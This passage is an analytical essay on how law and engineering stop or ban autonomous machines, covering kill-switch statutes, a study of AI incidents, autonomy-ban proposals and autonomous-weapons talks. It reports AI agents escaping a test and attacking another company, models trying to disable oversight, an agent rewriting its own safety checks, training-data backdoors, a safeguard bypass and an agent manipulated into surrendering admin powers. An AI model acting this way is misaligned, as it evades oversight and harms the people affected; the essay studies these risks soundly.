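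Lawmakers have proposed registers of machines, authorities that can order a machine to stop, and duties to build machines with a working stop function.

### The European Parliament's register, licence and electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution, opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot. It also says Asimov's laws must bind the designers, producers and operators of robots because "those laws cannot be converted into machine code". The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law, but was not a law itself. EUbusiness explained at the time that the Commission could refuse but had to give its reasons.

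The Parliament wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, possibly under a new European agency for robotics and AI. It defined a smart robot broadly, as a machine that gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, has a physical body, adapts to its surroundings and is not alive. A robot vacuum cleaner would probably qualify, so the resolution left the Commission to decide which categories to register. The register was mainly for tracing robots and paying for accidents, unlike Gibson's, which helps the police limit what machines can become. Under one option, each robot would have a number linking it to a compensation fund, and anyone who dealt with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and how much it would cover.

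The resolution also came with model licences for designers and users. The designers' licence included a request to build in obvious kill switches. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* describes these switches as part of a voluntary code and as a way for people to turn robots off in emergencies. "Licence" is a misleading name for what was a list of good practices. An authority can restrain drivers by refusing or revoking their licences, but nobody had to obtain the Parliament's licence.

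The European Parliament's best-known proposal was that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Its concern was compensation rather than robot rights, because the victim of a robot that made its own decisions might be unable to trace the damage to a particular person. But a robot has only the money it is given, so the maker, the owner or an insurer would still have to pay. The same resolution suggested limiting the liability of makers and owners who paid into a fund. A company could then have used a cheap, poorly funded robot to shield itself from claims by the people it injured. William Gibson had already joked about a similar arrangement in Neuromancer, where the AI Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship but a company owns its hardware and original software.

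The Commission never proposed the robotics law, but parts of the resolution reappeared elsewhere:

- **The register** became a public database under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It lists certain high-risk AI systems, not individual robots.
- **The agency** did not come into being. The Commission set up an AI Office inside its own administration instead.
- **The kill switch** moved from a voluntary licence into binding law, as a duty to make high-risk AI systems interruptible.
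- **Electronic personhood** went nowhere. More than 150 experts opposed it in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that recorded their decisions. The EU's new machinery law includes a narrower version of this.

### European duties to build a stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse its decisions. They must also stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

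The reference to a safe state is sensible because cutting the power can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody, but the Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. It also calls for overseers to resist trusting the machine. Bainbridge's work on automated plants suggests they will find this difficult, even with a good stop button.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

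The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, deals with robots more directly. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour by learning, the manufacturer must ensure that:

- the machine does not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move;
- software that performs a safety function records its safety-related decisions, and the records last for a year;
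- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

These rules resemble, in order, a geofence with a limit on tasks, the Parliament's black box and a modest form of corrigibility. They seem to rule out Sheckley's watchbirds, but the manufacturer still has to define the task, and the watchbirds never went beyond their task as they understood it.

Autonomous mobile machines must also, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information from the machine, stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may take these actions only when able to see the area where the machine is working, directly or through a camera. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is inactive, so a broken link leaves it idle, as it does with an expiring permission. The rule prevents an owner from running the machine after the supervisor's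 equipment has failed, but it cannot make the supervisor pay attention.

### Who may order a stop

A shutdown button is of little use unless somebody has the authority to press it. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examines forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems that are already running.

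The AI Act leaves the stop button with private companies. The human overseer may press it, and the company using the system must suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn or disabled, but they cannot press the button themselves. The company therefore has to judge whether the system has become dangerous, relying largely on the maker's instructions. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. The company may be the first to notice a problem, but it may also lose money by stopping the system.

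South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share it and no dedicated body coordinates them. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the competent agencies require a suspension or recall after a serious incident.

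The United States has no equivalent federal law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create one. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. These companies would have to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output;
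- cut off all its users;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then verify. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

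According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from one of the bill's sponsors, the bill would let the Secretary shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This can be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It can also occur without such harm, if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. That last condition comes close to full autonomy, though it would also cover a system that had misread its instructions.

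Another gap in the bill is its exemption for incidents during structured testing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and 700 of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers took the attack as a reason for more regulation, yet OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered the attack. The bill also does not require a shutdown to leave machines in a safe state. If a company stopped a model that was controlling a robot, the robot could lose its instructions halfway down a flight of stairs. The bill does tell the Secretary to consider requiring backup systems, and a backup would help in this case if the robot's makers had provided one.

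Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October, when Perez completed the current version of his study. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Few people would disagree with that, but it is harder to decide who should control the switch and what evidence they should need to use it.

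In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the models, their training and any derivatives under the developers' control. The governor vetoed it. A later law, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. S.B. 53 does not give the office that receives the reports any power to stop the model.

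The federal government has nevertheless already stopped an AI system, using export-control law, which was meant for something else. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

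In this case the government had enough leverage to halt two leading models within hours, but no procedure for deciding whether it should. It published neither the directive nor any specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process.

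### What stops harmful systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models from rival companies independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded cases in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213 incidents.

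Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80 per cent. That does not mean that a stop was impossible. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but something was missing. Perez sorted these by whether the missing element was a legal power or a piece of technology:

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal power missing | Technology missing |
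|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that act by themselves over several steps | 5 | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the rows above it, because it sorts the same incidents by kind of system.

The law usually made no provision for shutting a machine down. American courts, for example, used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and the courts could have stopped using it, but no institution was responsible for withdrawing it.

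The pattern is reversed for robots. Of the 30 technical gaps in the last row, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. A law allowing officials to shut the robot down would not have helped, because the collision was over before anyone could have used that power. The robot needed to detect the child, which is a governor's function.

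The table does not settle how much of the problem is legal. The two language models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents, and the study did not measure agreement on whether the gap was legal or technical. Perez also counted deepfakes and other harmful content spread through online platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Counting those cases as technical would make the legal share much smaller. The finding for physical harm depends less on this choice, but it rests on only 64 incidents.

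Perez puts a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in the "technology missing" group because the car's Autopilot could not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. That label may also be generous, since the car had a brake pedal and the driver did not use it in time.

The 241 successful stops came mostly from institutions:

- Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases.
- Government agencies ordered a stop in 58.
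- Courts ordered one in 41.
- Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34.
- A built-in technical stop worked in 32.

If a robot's safety system stops it a metre from somebody, usually no one reports an incident, so the database is more likely to miss the stops that worked best. This makes kill switches look less useful than they probably are. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

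Regulators can stop a machine quickly when it already needs official permission to operate. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test cars without drivers. The company could not lawfully run those tests without the permit, so the department did not need access to the cars' software. The US Federal Aviation Administration used a similar power in 2019, when it grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country on preliminary evidence. In most places, no one needs such permission to run a warehouse robot or a chatbot, so an official who wants to stop one has to find another legal power first.

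Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a machine that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and the company said the car was moving to a safer place to stop. The chatbot Grok kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is good evidence of a machine trying to preserve itself. It was far more common for people to ignore an available switch.

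That failure also happens with ordinary machines. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but telling people about a button costs far less than redesigning a machine.

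### No single plug

Even a well-informed person with clear authority might not know what to switch off. An AI agent can depend on computers belonging to several companies, and Perez identifies six places where somebody could intervene:

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions it has already issued |
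| Its access to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent may try another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud provider | The program may start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program and its pending requests |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
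| The electricity | A utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also destroy records |

He concludes that there is no single place where a system can be shut down. No law in force covers the last two places or the servers that run a deployed system, and none coordinates a stop across several places at once.

A central system described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) seems to answer this objection. OpenAI reports that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The claim that nobody could ever switch off an AI in a data centre is therefore too strong. A large system spread over many machines can have something very like a plug, provided that one company controls the machines and has prepared them.

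But OpenAI's system covers only one row of the table. It stops the model's output, but not a command that an agent has already sent to somebody else's computer. OpenAI also can't use it on a model that another company runs. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order to use it. In July, Hugging Face fought off the intruding agents without knowing who owned them, and OpenAI took another four days to trace them to its own test, a delay that a faster switch would not have shortened.

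Robots are easier to stop in one respect, since each has a body in a particular place that someone can block, unplug or pin down. A central halt is a poor substitute for stopping the robot on the spot. In 35 seconds, a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s could travel 70 metres. If it carried its own model on board, stopping the model in the data centre might not affect it. A central halt would be more useful against a fault shared by thousands of robots, because people could not stop them all one by one.

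Perez says physical equipment under an agent's control should have a marked manual switch that anybody present can use. He imagines a child alone in a kitchen with an overheating oven that an agent controls. The child has no account or password, so couldn't use an emergency stop in an app. For systems spread over many computers, he wants the law to make each company maintain a stop at the point it controls, with a plan for using the stops together that is agreed before the system starts.

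Stopping a machine does not reverse what it has already done. Perez suggests delaying some actions so that people have time to cancel them, for example by holding a payment before it becomes final or keeping deleted files recoverable. The Parliament's 2017 code for robotics engineers contained a similar idea, that robots should be programmed to identify which of their actions they can undo, and how. A robot could then move a misplaced crate back, but it still could not undo an injury.

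Some researchers propose building permissions into processors that expire unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews them. This is the real proposal closest to Gibson's shotgun, except that the machine stops if nobody renews its permissions. Whoever renewed them would have power over every computer that used the chips.

### Misuse of the stop

A stop that anyone can use is open to abuse. Officials at Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on escalators because they feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. They put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's transport authority leaves the button open to everyone and fines those who use it without good reason. For most robots, London's approach seems better, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a failure to stop when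 needed. An unnecessary stop can do more harm if the machine is holding up a patient or controlling a chemical process.

Restricting the stop to authorised people creates a different weakness, because the machine must recognise them. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger got an AI agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator's powers by changing a display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants a system separate from the agent to check who is giving the order. That system needs protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that were meant to shut the plant down safely.

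Governments can also misuse the power to shut systems down. An official might use it to punish a company, help a rival or silence a service that people use to criticise the government. Nothing on the public record shows such a motive in June, but outsiders could not have ruled one out, because the government published neither its order nor its evidence. The directive in *RoboCop* is also hidden, so outsiders cannot check it for misuse either.

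The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the June directive. Officials would have to identify an incident, respond proportionately and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey the order during either process. This is reasonable, because an order that waited for an appeal would be useless in an emergency, but it makes limiting how long the order lasts more important.

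The bill sets no such limit. Perez recommends that an emergency order give reasons, name the activity to be stopped and expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary. It should also state what the company must fix and who will certify that the system can restart. In June, Anthropic and the government worked out these details as they went along, and the models were back in less than three weeks. Under the bill, a company would have to shut down at once if ordered to, but the bill has no provision on who could allow a restart.

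## Proposals to ban full autonomy

A ban forbids people to build or use a machine, while a shutdown power lets officials stop one that already exists. Lawmakers who want a ban therefore have to describe the machine in advance and find someone to enforce the rule. Novelists imagined such bans long before any lawmaker proposed one.

### Bans in fiction

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor persuades the Erewhonians that machines will eventually replace them. They destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years and make further invention a crime. They choose 271 years after a long argument over a kind of mangle that washerwomen use, which is just recent enough to be banned. Centuries later, the country still has no modern machinery, and officials imprison a traveller after finding his watch.

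The professor's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", fills three chapters. He argues that the lack of consciousness in present machines does not guarantee that later ones will lack it, since nobody looking at the Earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have expected conscious creatures. He adds that machines have changed more in a few centuries than animals have in millions of years. Machines cannot reproduce unaided, but people already help them do so, as bees help red clover.

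The professor also argues that people depend on machines. They would die within weeks if they lost all their machines at once, and anyone who stops improving his machines loses out to rivals who carry on, so stopping gets harder every year. The professor fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. The argument from dependence is his best because it works even if machines never become conscious, while his other arguments show only that conscious machines are possible.

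Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the digger's forearm, and a train is a fast foot that hundreds of people can share, so he argues that people who destroy their machines maim themselves. He loses the debate, but he is right about spades and trains, which go where someone directs them. His reply does not cover a fully autonomous machine, which would choose its own direction and so would not be a limb in his sense. The Erewhonian ban goes by a machine's age, so it does not distinguish autonomous machines from those that people direct.

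In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people fought a holy war against computers and conscious robots about 10,000 years before the story begins. Scripture now forbids making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". One character explains that people had handed their thinking to machines, hoping to become free, but this only let the people who had the machines enslave them. On her account, the danger came from the machines' owners, so a machine that obeyed perfectly would have been just as bad.

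In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, most governments ban robots on Earth between 2003 and 2007, except for research, because trade unions fear for jobs and some religious groups object. Robots still work in space. The manufacturer had hoped to prevent the ban by selling robots that moved only with a rider, like the older ones on Mercury in "Runaround". In "Evidence", a rival accuses the politician Stephen Byerley of being a robot. Byerley refuses an examination on privacy grounds, then punches a heckler, which the First Law should prevent a robot from doing. Susan Calvin later points out that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot.

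Asimov's Earth gives up the least. It still benefits from the robots' work in space, and it later lets four giant computers run its economy, because the public objected to robots that walk about. The Erewhonians give up the most, even machines as harmless as the mangle. The people of *Dune* keep their starships, but they must train people to calculate like computers, and their navigators depend on a drug from a single planet. Whoever controls that planet can extort everyone else. In the later novels, engineers on the planet Ix profit by selling devices that come close to breaking the ban.

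### Agents that write their own code

The best-known recent argument for a ban concerns software. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The definition covers how the agent operates, not who chose its goal, so an agent could meet it while faithfully doing what its user asked.

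Their scale has five levels:

| Level | What the AI model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each step works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to put into it | What the program does overall |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, how, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
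| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

The argument has three premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. An agent that can write and run code without limits can override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this.

To support the first premise, Mitchell and her co-authors collected statements about agents from research papers, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values. For nine of these, including safety, privacy and security, they conclude that risk rises with autonomy. For the other five, such as efficiency and helpfulness, they find that benefits rise as well. These conclusions are considered judgements, since they did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

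The premise that risk rises with autonomy is plausible for agents that differ only in their level of autonomy. It is much weaker for comparing different machines, because the risk also depends on what each machine has access to. An agent that only picks from a list of tools could empty a bank account if one of the tools gave it access, while an agent that writes its own programs on a computer with no outside connection could do little damage. Giving up control can also make people safer, as it did for a student pilot whose F-16 pulled itself out of a dive while he was unconscious. Mitchell and colleagues could accept that case, since the F-16's system does one narrow job within fixed limits.

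The second premise is partly true by definition. If full autonomy means running code beyond the limits, a fully autonomous agent has already got past them. The table's top level is broader, since it includes any agent that creates and runs new code, and programmers use such agents every day. Whether one of these could override a limit depends on where the limit is. The agent can delete a limit written in a file it can edit. New code alone would not override a brake on a separate circuit, because the agent would need to find a fault in the circuit or talk somebody into disconnecting it. Software barriers fall in between. The OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test in July 2026 show that such barriers can fail, so the premise holds as a warning about what could happen.

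On the third premise, the paper considers the claim that highly general AI would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. It answers that people should keep some control over such a system too. This states the position fairly but does not show that a controlled agent could do everything an uncontrolled one could. But anyone who wants to release a system that nobody can stop ought to name the benefit that requires it, and few supporters of general AI have tried to do so.

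The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for keeping a person between a warning and a launch. It provides little evidence about code-writing agents, because the computers were at the bottom of the autonomy scale and only displayed a number, while people decided everything else.

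### Machines that set their own objectives

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, come closer to the philosophers' meaning of full autonomy. They borrow a three-level scale from a 1990 work on intelligent control. At level 1 a machine achieves objectives set for it, at level 2 it adapts to changes around it, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

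The most serious of their 12 arguments is that a machine able to replace its goal might adopt one that is disastrous for humanity. They rely on Totschnig's case that machines could in principle replace their goals. As evidence that this already happens, they cite experiments in which leading AI models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. But those models were still pursuing the goal in their instructions, like HAL and unlike Radius. The experiments are much better evidence for another of their arguments, that AI may get round human control.

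Their security argument also deserves attention. An attacker can make a model misbehave on a chosen signal, and perform normally otherwise, by slipping a few altered examples, sometimes fewer than 50, into its training data. Without an overseer, people might not notice until the signal came. Other arguments on the list, such as job losses and social bias, are reasons to worry about AI in general. For example, a machine with a fixed goal can replace a bookkeeper as easily as a fully autonomous one can.

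Adewumi and colleagues reply to six counterarguments. One is that human involvement slows progress. They answer that removing people would leave them without a meaningful role, which is a real loss, though a patient waiting for a new drug might accept it. Another is that developers should simply build friendly AI. They answer that developers already try, and that training for helpfulness can work against training for harmlessness. They welcome companies' safety procedures but point out that models have misbehaved despite them.

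The most interesting counterargument is John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim's claim that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. In Kant's philosophy, acting autonomously means acting on reasons that any rational agent could accept, so a machine that harmed people for its own ends would not be autonomous. Adewumi and colleagues object that human beings are autonomous and often behave badly. Hooker and Kim could answer that people are not acting autonomously when they behave badly. A better objection is that their conclusion offers no protection from machines that escape human command but are not ethical enough to count as autonomous.

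The two proposals would ban different systems. A coding agent that rewrites its own safety checks to finish its user's task is fully autonomous by Mitchell and her co-authors' definition, but it has not developed an objective of its own. A robot that took up a new purpose while a person watched it and could switch it off would be at level 3 but still permissible under the second proposal. Neither paper names an authority to enforce its ban. Adewumi and colleagues leave it to developers and others in each field to decide what responsible oversight should involve.

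### The line between prohibited and regulated weapons

Government efforts to limit autonomy are most advanced for weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person has told it what sort of target to look for. This is operational autonomy, so a ban on "killer robots" would apply to machines that have no purposes of their own.

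The draft divides these weapons into two groups. It prohibits the use of any that cannot comply with the laws of war, including those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Armed forces could use the rest under human judgement and control, which would include:

- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself;
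- a guarantee that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during the attack.

The first two items resemble geofences, expiring permissions and off switches. The third comes closest to a ban on full autonomy, and it would have prevented the deployment of Sheckley's watchbirds.

Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law, which bars armies from using any indiscriminate weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore wants stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, in words close to those of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.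 These objects remain military, whereas a bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning may be full of schoolchildren by the time a weapon reaches it.

### Whether machines could fight more lawfully

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Other supporters of a ban argue that nobody can punish a machine for a war crime, and that leaders will go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers.

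Ronald Arkin, who designed the governor that would veto unlawful attacks, makes the best-known case against a ban. He argues that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and that a robot would have none of these motives. Because it need not protect itself, it could hold its fire until it was sure of its target. It could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin holds that even an imperfect robot would be an improvement if it behaved better than human soldiers, and he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

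Arkin acknowledges that he is comparing human soldiers with robots that do not exist yet, and he has favoured a moratorium until robots meet the standard over a permanent ban. His strongest point is that a robot can wait to be shot at before it fires, and so avoid some mistakes that a frightened young soldier would make. But an army would have to choose to build it that way, and an army that wanted to reduce civilian deaths might prevent some by giving its soldiers stricter orders. The robot's restraint also would not help if it could not tell a man with a rifle from a man with a spade. The evidence so far supports the ICRC's narrower position more than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons. The danger of misjudging people is much greater than that of misjudging warships, and navies have long used automatic guns against incoming missiles.

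Some disagreement would remain even if the technology improved. If robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers, Arkin would not want a ban, but people who think it degrading for a machine to decide who dies still would.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several safeguards had been removed from it. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. A limit on weapons that change their own missions was also removed. France's delegate listed that limit among the missing elements a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

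By then, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). They included 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Delegates met in Geneva for five days in November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

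On 21 November, the states gave experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", as Anews reports, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, because the states have agreed for the first time to draft a text, but any of them can still stop it from becoming law.

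Russia resisted most openly. In September its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The delegate also claimed, much as Arkin does, that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States preferred to clarify how existing law applies and asked for more time. Its defence secretary had earlier promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* takes this line as a sign of the government's wider attitude. India wanted to avoid stigmatising a new technology. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

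The position of some American allies is less clear. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing the *Guardian*, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. Yet France's delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and both France and Germany had put their names to the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, on behalf of states ready to negotiate. These positions may be compatible, since a government can be willing to negotiate a treaty and still hope that it will be weak.

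Supporters could instead use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Panama suggested exploring this in September. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Either course would be quicker, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not take part.

### Definition, verification and competition

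In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones. People chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could finish the strike by itself even if the enemy jammed its radio link, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes. The December 2025 draft's definition probably excludes such a drone, since a person selected the target. It would include a drone whose software let it look for any bomber on the airfield, though the two drones could look identical to an inspector.

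The word "lethal" poses another problem because it might seem to exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment. The draft therefore states that a weapon can qualify even if a particular use kills nobody. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes Austria's warning that a poor definition, adopted for the sake of consensus, could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries".

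Verifying compliance is even harder. Erewhon's officials could find a watch by searching a traveller's pockets, and real inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for traces of nerve gas. But they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person will choose its target, and its owner could install the forbidden software after they left. Records of each attack would help, if the owner kept them honestly and let outsiders read them. Under the draft, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and there would be no inspectors. Like Byerley, a government could refuse an examination on grounds that sound respectable, such as military secrecy.

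Weak verification makes competition worse. BTW Media reported that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma" after the United States and China declined to sign a set of principles on its use. For example, two rival governments might each value being the only one with autonomous weapons at 4, neither having them at 3, both having them at 2, and being the only one without them at 1. Each gains by building the weapons whatever the other does, but if both build them, each gets 2 instead of 3.

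A ban can change this if cheats expect to be caught. Let p be the chance that inspectors discover a secret programme in time for the rival to catch up. Cheating is then worth:

4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p

Keeping to the ban is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice unless p, the chance of being caught, is above one half. With these numbers, inspectors could sustain the ban if they caught three cheats in four, but not if they caught one in four.

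The calculation assumes that both sides would rather live without the weapons. Russia's statement in September suggests that Russia would not, or at least that it expects to do well if everybody has them. Better inspections would not persuade such a government to join. A ban can also lose members when a powerful neighbour stays outside it, as happened with the treaty against anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined, and many destroyed their stockpiles, but Russia never signed and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave.

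## When a robot should refuse an order

Bans, switches and supervisors are meant to keep machines under human control. But people give bad orders, by mistake or on purpose, and a robot that obeys every order will carry those out. Guide-dog trainers were already working on this problem in the 1930s.

### The dog at the kerb

A blind person and a guide dog share the work of crossing a road. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn across their path or run the lights, and if it sees one, it stays where it is until the way is clear. The school calls this "intelligent disobedience" and also trains its dogs to ignore an order to step off the edge of a subway platform.

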